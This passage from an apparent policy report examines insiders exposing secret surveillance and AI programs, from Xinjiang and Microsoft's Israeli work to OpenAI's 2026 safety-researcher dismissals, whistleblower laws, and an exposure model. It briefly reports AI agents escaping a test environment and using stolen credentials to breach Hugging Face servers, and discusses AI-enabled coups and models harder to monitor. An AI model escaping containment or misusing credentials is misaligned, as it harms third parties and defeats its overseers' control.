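The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left in May 2026, and Israeli media linked the departure to violations of the company's code of ethics. Several other managers reportedly left too. None of this appears in Microsoft's summary. In *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026), the digital rights group EFF welcomed the departure but complained that the company had not disclosed all its findings or said exactly which services it had suspended.

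Employees who protested openly lost their jobs sooner. In August 2025, while the inquiry was under way, police arrested seven people who had occupied Smith's office. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that two were Microsoft employees and five were former employees and outside activists. Microsoft fired both employees, and soon afterwards two more who had joined protests on its premises, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest* reported 25 arrests in eight days and said Microsoft cited serious breaches of its policies.

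Microsoft fired the four over protests on its premises, not for leaking, and most employers would object to strangers and staff occupying an executive's office. About a month later, the company disabled some of the services. The protests may have made it take the newspaper's evidence more seriously, though the timing doesn't prove that. Microsoft did not meet the protesters' demand that it stop working for the Israeli military. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports that they were still making that demand a year later.

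In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission that Microsoft's Irish business had helped to process illegal surveillance data. It sent internal Microsoft files with the complaint, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). Irish Legal News' *Irish data watchdog urged to investigate Microsoft's work for IDF* reported that some of the material came from whistleblowers at Microsoft. The commission said it was assessing the complaint, according to Agence France-Presse's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025).

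Documents that +972 Magazine described show that Israel's justice and finance ministries worried that if intelligence were stored abroad, a lawsuit might force a cloud company to hand it over. Unit 8200 stored intelligence abroad despite these concerns.

### The Xinjiang platform and the China Cables

In Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines information from checkpoints, cameras, phone searches and home visits, and sends officers the names of people to investigate. A state-owned military contractor, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, supplied it.

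Human Rights Watch worked out part of the system without a leak by analyzing the mobile app that officers used with the platform. Its analysis, published in 2019, found that the app directed police to look into people who used too much electricity, avoided the front door or collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Much of the app's code seemed to follow simple rules, so calling the platform "AI" may overstate its sophistication. The researchers could study only the app, not the central system or what happened to the people it flagged.

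The China Cables, secret government papers that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published on 24 November 2019, include a manual for running detention camps and four bulletins about the platform. One bulletin covers a week in June 2017, when the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials detained about two-thirds of them, sending 15,683 to camps for what they called "education and training" and placing another 706 in criminal detention.

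Another bulletin concerns Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones. The surveillance platform identified more than 1.8 million Zapya users in Xinjiang and flagged about 40,000 of them for police to investigate. Many people presumably used the app to share music or films.

A later leak gives some idea of what the detainees had done, which the bulletins do not show. Human Rights Watch studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 people whom the authorities in Aksu prefecture had detained after the platform flagged them. Officials cited terrorism or extremism as the reason in only about a tenth of the cases.

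The officers using Lavender at least tested a sample of its choices before relying on them. In the Chinese bulletins, success is measured by how many of the flagged people officials had dealt with. An insider who wanted to show that such a system was inaccurate might have no error rate to leak, because nobody had calculated one.

### How the papers left China

Asiye Abdulaheb, a Uyghur who had worked for state institutions in Xinjiang, told *The New York Times* and the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* in December 2019 that she had helped release the papers. She had lived in the Netherlands for about ten years. She said someone had sent her 24 pages electronically that June, but she would not say who. She posted part of the material on Twitter, and the papers later reached journalists.

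Abdulaheb said she then received threats, including a message that she would end up cut into pieces in the rubbish bin outside her door. In September her former husband, Jasur Abibula, travelled to Dubai at an old friend's invitation. He said Chinese security officials met him there, questioned him about her and gave him a memory stick to insert into her computer. He told her about it when he got home. She decided to speak publicly because she thought attention would make her family safer.

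Abdulaheb was not working inside the program when she passed the papers on. Somebody in China presumably took the larger risk of copying them. In December 2019 the Associated Press reported that officials in Xinjiang were deleting data, destroying documents and restricting access to information because of this leak and a separate one to *The New York Times*. It also reported accounts from Uyghurs abroad that the authorities had detained government workers while hunting for the sources. Nobody outside China can say whether the detained workers had leaked anything.

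The Chinese embassy in London called the papers a fabrication. Specialists who examined them for the journalists judged them authentic. The papers also match what Human Rights Watch had found in the app several months earlier, which is valuable evidence because the app and the papers came to light separately.

The leak probably added urgency to an effort in the US Congress to act on Xinjiang that was already under way. The Senate had passed a bill before the leak, and the House of Representatives passed its own bill on sanctions nine days after publication, by 407 votes to 1. A version became law in June 2020. The next month the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Zhu Hailun, the security official whose name was on the camp manual.

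An effect inside China is harder to find. On 9 December 2019 the governor of Xinjiang said everyone in the "training" centres had graduated. Some camps closed, but the authorities had also sent large numbers of Uyghurs to prison through the courts. The government did not announce an independent review of the platform, and no Chinese court or legislature could demand one.

### The GoLaxy and Geedge documents

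Two sets of documents from Chinese technology companies became public in 2025. Both are informative, but it is doubtful whether they count as whistleblowing.

In August researchers at Vanderbilt University reported on 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents described a system that uses AI to track online debate, build profiles of individuals and write propaganda suited to them. GoLaxy had collected information on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The researchers also saw signs that the company had worked on influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The documents did not show that it had run a campaign in the United States, and the company denied targeting American officials.

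A company may exaggerate in its documents, especially if it wrote them to win customers. An insider could explain which parts of GoLaxy's system worked, who had paid for it and whether anyone had used it. Without a source who can answer those questions in public, readers have to judge the claims from the documents alone.

The second set was far larger, with more than 100,000 documents from Geedge Networks, a company that sells internet censorship and surveillance equipment. Amnesty International, the research group InterSecLab and several news organisations reported on them in September. One of Geedge's founders is Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's "Great Firewall". The documents showed that Geedge had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Most of its equipment inspects and blocks internet traffic, which does not necessarily require AI, but customers could add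 AI later because the equipment already sits where the traffic passes.

A website that hosts material from politically motivated hackers then posted hundreds of gigabytes of files from Geedge and a related Chinese laboratory. This makes a hack a serious possibility, although an employee could also have supplied the files. If a hacker took them, they show that a surveillance company failed to protect its own network, but are not evidence that any employee was willing to speak.

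## Insiders at AI companies and the limits of their protection

Most people who build advanced AI work for companies. Unless they handle government secrets, they can usually talk to a reporter without facing prosecution under the Espionage Act, though they may lose their jobs and shares, and the company may sue them. They also have some collective power, because AI companies compete hard for skilled staff. In 2018 Google's employees used that power to end a military contract.

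### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon created Project Maven in April 2017 to build software that could pick out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google joined later that year without announcing it. Employees argued about the work on an internal mailing list, and the technology news site *Gizmodo* reported on the work in March 2018. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review.

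More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. Leaks also undermined the company's account of the deal. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told staff it was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that executives hoped it would eventually bring in $250 million a year. In another email, a senior scientist urged colleagues to avoid mentioning AI when they announced the deal.

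On 1 June, less than three months after the first story, Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

The Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main one, and in 2024 it won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and is now among the companies putting AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. The protest kept Google out of some military work for several years, but it probably did little to slow Maven.

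The Maven protest also depended on conditions that a secret AI program would lack. The Pentagon had announced the project publicly, and thousands of Google employees could discuss the company's part in it on Google's own systems. On a classified contract, the few engineers with clearances could not legally tell their colleagues what they were building.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

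In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused could lose company equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back former employees' vested equity. He also said the company had never taken back anyone's. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading them closely. But the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. The company soon dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to criticize it.

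On 4 June a group of insiders published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counted 11 current and former OpenAI employees among the signers, and two from Google DeepMind. About half of them stayed anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted in full, asked AI companies to:

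- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets
- refrain from punishing employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Companies had the most reason to resist the last request, because it would let each employee decide when the other processes had failed. *Platformer* complained that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. That was a fair criticism, though some of the signers still worked at the companies and could have lost their jobs for giving details. Kokotajlo, who had already left, was more specific. He told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval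 from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft initially denied this but later confirmed it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former employee, lost his job at OpenAI that spring. He said he had sent the board a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that OpenAI later fired him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and that sharing drafts this way was normal. OpenAI disputed parts of his account, and thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that the details came from Aschenbrenner himself.

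In a July 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, unnamed whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get permission before giving information to federal authorities. The next month, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements. He later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites restrictive agreements of this kind as a reason for the bill.

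### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI again faced accusations of silencing staff in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the departure of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety.

In July OpenAI revealed an accident in which a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

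OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what each researcher had done.

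The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Their accounts differ from one another:

- **Korbak** said on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him over the way he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along.
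- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He said that senior people supported the work, that he consulted his managers and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

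The three also denied leaking information for an article in The Information, a technology news outlet, about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work.

Neither side has proved its case. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing confidential material or inviting a lawsuit, but it has given outsiders little reason to believe the policies were as clear as it says. Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. This explanation fits Korbak and Balesni better than it fits Wang, whose dispute was apparently about an inbox.

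*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) and *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (CBS News, 2026) both reported the researchers' wider complaint that the dismissals would discourage other staff from speaking. This could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. An employee who sees three colleagues fired over contacts and access they thought were allowed may well stop talking to outside experts until the rules are clearer. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out those rules and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.

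California already requires large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, so Nolan (2026) slightly overstated the case in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* by arguing that companies alone decide what the public learns about such incidents. But the state does not have to publish those reports individually, and an evaluator like METR usually sees only what a company agrees to show it. At the end of October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

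### The employers' case and the hidden recorder

AI companies have good reasons to restrict what their staff disclose. A training method that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop may fit on a few pages, and once it is public, trade secret law no longer protects it. Foreign governments and companies also want this information. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

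Companies also depend on trust within teams and with outside evaluators. Engineers are more likely to describe a failed safety test candidly if they expect what they say to stay inside the company. If an employee gives METR more than the company agreed to share, the company may give evaluators less access, even if the employee meant well.

OpenAI had a different security problem at almost the same time as the dismissals. On 30 September, its staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there for about two days.

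ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its own AI models to work out where the device came from. The company also put a camera in the room, which filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television. The FBI arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had seen no sign that he had taken source code, customer data or model weights.

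Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, but have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or spying for Saudi Arabia. The complaint does not say what he planned to do with the recordings. Prosecutors later alleged that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official had bought the tickets his wife and son used to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026).

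His lawyer argued that the government had admitted finding no new evidence for either theory, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which drew on CNBC's reporting. On 24 November, a magistrate judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, and a hearing was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

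Nothing connects Alfozan to the three researchers, and there is no public sign that he was trying to expose wrongdoing. But the case will affect people who are trying to do so. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers wanted AI companies to limit more tightly what employees can see. That would be a sensible response to spying, but it would also reduce the number of employees who could recognise an abuse, as compartmentalisation does in government.

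Under a useful exception in the U.S. Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people cannot be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The exception does not cover reports of dangers that are still legal, or disclosures to newspapers or private evaluators.

### What the laws protect

The table compares four measures. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Grassley's bill, S. 1792, has not become law. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026.

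| Measure | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's frontier AI law | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate or correct the problem | A lawsuit, a court order against the reprisal, and legal fees |
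| RAISE Act (New York) | Nobody under the act itself; general state labour law protects current and former employees and some contractors | Under the labour law, a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | A lawsuit for reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| S. 1792 (federal bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | A manager, a regulator, law enforcement, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress | A complaint to the Labor Department, then possibly a jury trial; reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
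| EU directive | Workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors and their staff, and shareholders | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in some circumstances | Compensation and interim relief under national law; the employer has to justify its treatment of the whistleblower |

SB 53 covers only some workers and some risks. It protects a safety researcher but not a data-centre technician or a contractor, although California's general labour law protects other employees who report lawbreaking. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity. A researcher who feared that a lawful military program would use the company's model recklessly might therefore have no protection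 under SB 53, regardless of how many people could die.

The RAISE Act adds little protection for whistleblowers. Early drafts protected employees, but legislators removed those provisions. New York's existing labour law provides much of the missing protection and covers more kinds of staff than SB 53 does.

The EU directive is the only one of the four that can protect someone who goes to the press. The person must usually have reported the problem first and seen no adequate action within a few months, but can go public immediately if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. "Right to Warn" asked for something close to this.

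However, the directive leaves national security to the member states and does not override their laws on classified information. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An engineer in Paris or Berlin who works on a secret targeting model would have to rely on national law for protection.

None of these laws would clearly have protected Korbak for sharing information with METR, even if he believed it revealed a catastrophic risk, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Legislators wrote the lists of recipients with regulators and managers in mind, but private evaluators now do some of the most important technical checks on AI companies. A law could name accredited evaluators as recipients. Companies could also state in their agreements with evaluators what staff may share with them.

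### An engineer with classified evidence

S. 1792, the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would give considerable protection to employees who work on ordinary commercial AI. They could report a danger that was not yet illegal. Aschenbrenner's warning about spies would probably have qualified as a report of a security lapse, at least if he made it to a manager. Companies could not use contracts, including private arbitration agreements, to take these rights away.

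The bill borrows its procedure from an aviation safety law. The employee would only need to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. If the Labor Department took more than 180 days to decide, the employee could ask for a jury trial in federal court. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but that may help less than it seems, because the aviation law gives employees only 90 days to file the initial complaint.

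The bill does not mention classified information. It protects only a "lawful act", which creates a serious problem for someone working on a government network. Suppose an engineer at an AI company helps run a targeting model on a secret Pentagon network. The engineer discovers that the company told the Pentagon the model had passed a test for recognising ambulances, when the classified results show that it had failed.

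The engineer could lawfully report the results to a manager who has the right clearance and works on the same project, and the bill would forbid the company to punish the engineer for doing so. But emailing the results to the Labor Department or a member of Congress would probably be a crime, so the bill would not protect the engineer.

An insider could lawfully report to Congress through the existing channels for cleared contractors, which run mainly through inspectors general. The bill might provide an extra remedy, because it covers reports to "any committee of Congress". A report to an inspector general is less certain to count. The bill doesn't name inspectors general, although a court might accept that an inspector general's office is a law enforcement agency.

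The engineer could still have trouble winning a case. The Labor Department might not have investigators with the necessary clearances, and the government could use the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of court. An agency could also end the engineer's job by suspending their clearance. The bill restricts employers and appears not to cover an agency that does not pay the engineer, so it would leave the *Egan* ruling unchanged.

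Congress could fix part of this by naming inspectors general and cleared committee staff as recipients and stating how employees should send them classified evidence. It would also have to decide what happens to an employee's job during a clearance dispute. Without these changes, the bill would be least useful for checking the most secret programs.

The Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee has jurisdiction over the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee said 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, had urged the committee's chairman to support it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

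### When the company objects: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic itself made public a dispute with the Pentagon over secret AI work. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models were already running on classified networks. Its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, but the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

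Unnamed sources had told reporters about the disagreement in January. On 26 February Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained it in a public statement and refused to give way. He said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

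The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and because a supplier that withdrew a system during a war could put soldiers in danger. It is weaker on surveillance, because the law has not caught up with what AI can do with purchased data.

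The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

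Unlike an employee, Anthropic could publish the terms it objected to without revealing anything classified, pay for lawyers, and survive the loss of a large customer. It also had a commercial interest in appearing cautious. Its statement had some effect on OpenAI, which had announced its own agreement for classified work on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI faced heavy criticism and within days added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

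But the dispute was about what the Pentagon might do and did not expose a secret program. A company may know very little about how a customer uses its model on a classified network, just as Microsoft said it had not known how Unit 8200 was using its cloud. In February *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would not say whether this was true.

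A public dispute can make it easier for employees to speak. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, which they could do without disclosing anything about their employers' contracts. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned over the company's Pentagon agreement. She said OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation.

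## How AI changes an insider's chances of exposing a program

An insider's chances of exposing a secret AI program depend partly on how many people know about it and how closely their employer watches them, and AI is changing both. Most of the evidence about whistleblowers predates that change, so it is only a starting point for estimating those chances now.

### Who speaks up and what it costs them

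Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 whistleblowers picked at random from lists of notable cases on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The most common was intelligence, with a fifth of the cases. Where the sources were unclear, the researchers gave a range, counting every unclear case as a "no" for the low end and as a "yes" for the high end.

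At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act at least partly for moral reasons. The researchers compared several accounts of each case because people tend to describe their own motives generously. At least a third also had a grudge, as Jeffrey Sterling apparently did. Moral motives and grudges often went together, so a grudge is a poor reason to ignore a whistleblower's report.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unfair dismissal, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%.

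These percentages describe famous whistleblowers who succeeded. The lists leave out people whose reports had no effect and people who decided to keep quiet. Only 13% of the sample sought anonymity, for example, probably because anonymous sources rarely become famous. The retaliation figure could be too high or too low. Dramatic punishment helps make a case famous, but an employer who punishes someone early enough may stop the case from becoming public.

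At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Few people in a compartmented AI program would know that much. Continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in cases where the end date is known.

### A model of how long secrets last

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how quickly large conspiracies come to light. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for instance, would have been exposed long ago, but his model also gives a rough way to think about secret programs.

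Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The expected number of exposures per year is then

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret comes out within t years is

1 − e^(−φt).

When φ is small, it is almost the same as the chance of exposure in a single year.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the NSA program that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated long after penicillin became available; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic methods. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out, and worked backwards. PRISM lasted about six years and the NSA had about 30,000 staff, which gives a p of 4.09 in a million. The FBI case lasted just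 as long but involved at most 500 people, so its p is 245 in a million, about 60 times higher.

Grimes used the lowest figure to favor the conspirators as much as possible. The table applies both figures to a program that stays secret for ten years unless an insider exposes it.

| People who know | Chance of exposure in ten years, PRISM estimate | Chance of exposure in ten years, FBI estimate |
|---|---|---|
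| 30,000 | 68% | More than 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 11% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 51% |
| 30 | 0.12% | 7% |

Five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a mistake in the paper. The second formula works only if the number of people who know the secret stays the same. When Grimes applied it to a shrinking group, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out eventually fell as people died, although a secret that has come out can't become secret again. The corrected version adds up the risk year by year. The mistake does not affect the table, because the table assumes a constant group.

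The columns differ too much for any single number to be trustworthy. For 300 people, exposure is either very unlikely or slightly more likely than not, depending on the column. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) makes several further criticisms, most of them right.

Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. This probably makes his p too high. But he counted everyone at the NSA as knowing about PRISM, which makes p too low. If only 1,000 people knew, p would be about 30 times higher, and a group of 300 would have a 30% chance of exposure within ten years instead of 1.2%. There is no way to tell which error is larger.

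The model also treats insiders as identical people who decide independently, but real insiders influence each other. A resignation can encourage others, and prosecuting one person can silence a whole office. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that past events don't change the chance of a leak next year. But sending someone to prison for leaking probably would change that chance.

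Finally, Grimes assumed that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen points out that Mark Klein described the NSA's cable-tapping years before Snowden, with little result, and that Snowden succeeded because he brought proof. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, had tried repeatedly to expose it before anyone took notice.

### Fewer people who could object

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove an old check on people who want to seize power. Such people have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do that work, a small group can manage without soldiers and officials.

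AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes the same argument about secret programs and artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. AGI would let a company do secret research with fewer people than Google needed for Project Maven or Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that Google abandoned after a leak and staff protests.

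Developing a leading model has taken a few hundred people or more. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted the contributors named in developers' papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. By the PRISM estimate, a secret project with as many people as GPT-4 would have about a 1% chance of exposure in ten years, and one with as many as Gemini about 5%.

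Those figures look far too low for a company. Reporters learned of Google's part in Maven within months, although that project was unclassified. The model is more useful for comparisons. If p stays at the PRISM estimate, cutting insiders from 3,000 to 300 reduces the chance of exposure in ten years to roughly a tenth. With the FBI estimate, the same cut only about halves the chance. So whatever the true value of p, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are right about the direction of the effect.

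However, p would probably change too. Leaders who need only 30 people can choose the most loyal ones and watch them closely. Those people would also know that if one of them leaked, investigators would have only 30 suspects. The FBI found Reality Winner quickly because only six people had printed the document she leaked. On the other hand, each member of a small team understands more of the program and could give a reporter or an inspector general a fuller account.

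A program that starts with a large staff and automates later would gain less secrecy than it might seem. Suppose 3,000 people work on it at first and half of those remaining leave each year. Under the corrected model, the chance of exposure over ten years would be about 2% if people who left could no longer expose it, compared with 11% if the staff stayed at 3,000. But former employees still know what they did. Although they can no longer copy documents and their knowledge goes out of date, some will have a new grudge.

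Insiders can also object by protesting or resigning. Google gave up its Maven contract because of staff protests and resignations, after the story was already public. If 12 people left a team of 30, the work might stop altogether, unless AI could replace them. People who refuse to do a job that AI can do just as well have very little power to stop it. This part of the argument does not depend on Grimes's model and may be more important than the part about leaks.

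AI would reduce the number of insiders most in surveillance and targeting, which have traditionally employed many analysts. A sabotage operation may need only a few dozen people already, so AI would cut few of them. The public knows how briefly Israeli officers checked Lavender's targets because some of those officers told +972 Magazine. If the army had removed the check, those officers would not have been there as witnesses.

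Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that companies are working to automate their own researchers, and that humans remain important in AI development but this will probably change substantially within several years. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI can do all the engineering, there will still be leaders, staff who build and maintain data centres, and people who oversee how the system is used.

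The leaders would know the most but would usually have approved the program, while the technicians might know only that the machines were busy. Automation would remove many of the engineers and analysts in between, who understand the work without having ordered it. That would be a serious loss of potential whistleblowers, though not a complete one, since at least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were executives.

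### AI that watches the staff

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA began to treat all its employees as possible risks. It monitored staff for unusual activity and required two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, as Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, described in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. A two-person rule would make it much harder for a systems administrator to copy an archive alone.

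Older monitoring systems mostly record actions, such as who printed a file. That was enough to identify Daniel Hale. Language models can also read what employees write to each other, at a scale no human security office could manage.

In March 2025 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a search of the chat systems that intelligence staff use for top-secret work. The office was looking for leakers and for conversations it considered obscene or unprofessional, according to Government Executive's *US spy chief probing classified chat rooms to pursue leakers*. Gabbard said her office was "aggressively pursuing" recent leakers and would hold them accountable. The announcement apparently did not mention AI.

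Four months later, *The Washington Post* reported that a team Gabbard had created, the Director's Initiatives Group, had sought emails and chat logs from several intelligence agencies and planned to use AI tools on them. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Lofgren (2025), six House Democrats asked the intelligence community's acting inspector general to investigate. They feared the group would look for analysts it thought disloyal to the administration. They also asked whether the group had obtained any messages yet, so the report is evidence only of a plan.

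The government has a legitimate interest in finding people who leak secrets, and employees on classified networks know that their employer monitors them. But disloyalty is a much vaguer target than leaking. An AI system that looks for disloyalty would probably pick out people who had complained to colleagues about a program, including those who then reported it properly. Thomas Drake and Jeffrey Sterling both came under suspicion partly because they had objected through official channels.

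Even an accurate AI tool for finding leakers would flag many innocent people. If 10 of 100,000 employees are talking to reporters, and the tool catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would list about 1,009 people, about 1,000 of them innocent. Investigators could then search each person's files and messages. An employee considering a complaint might reasonably decide to avoid the subject, even in private conversation.

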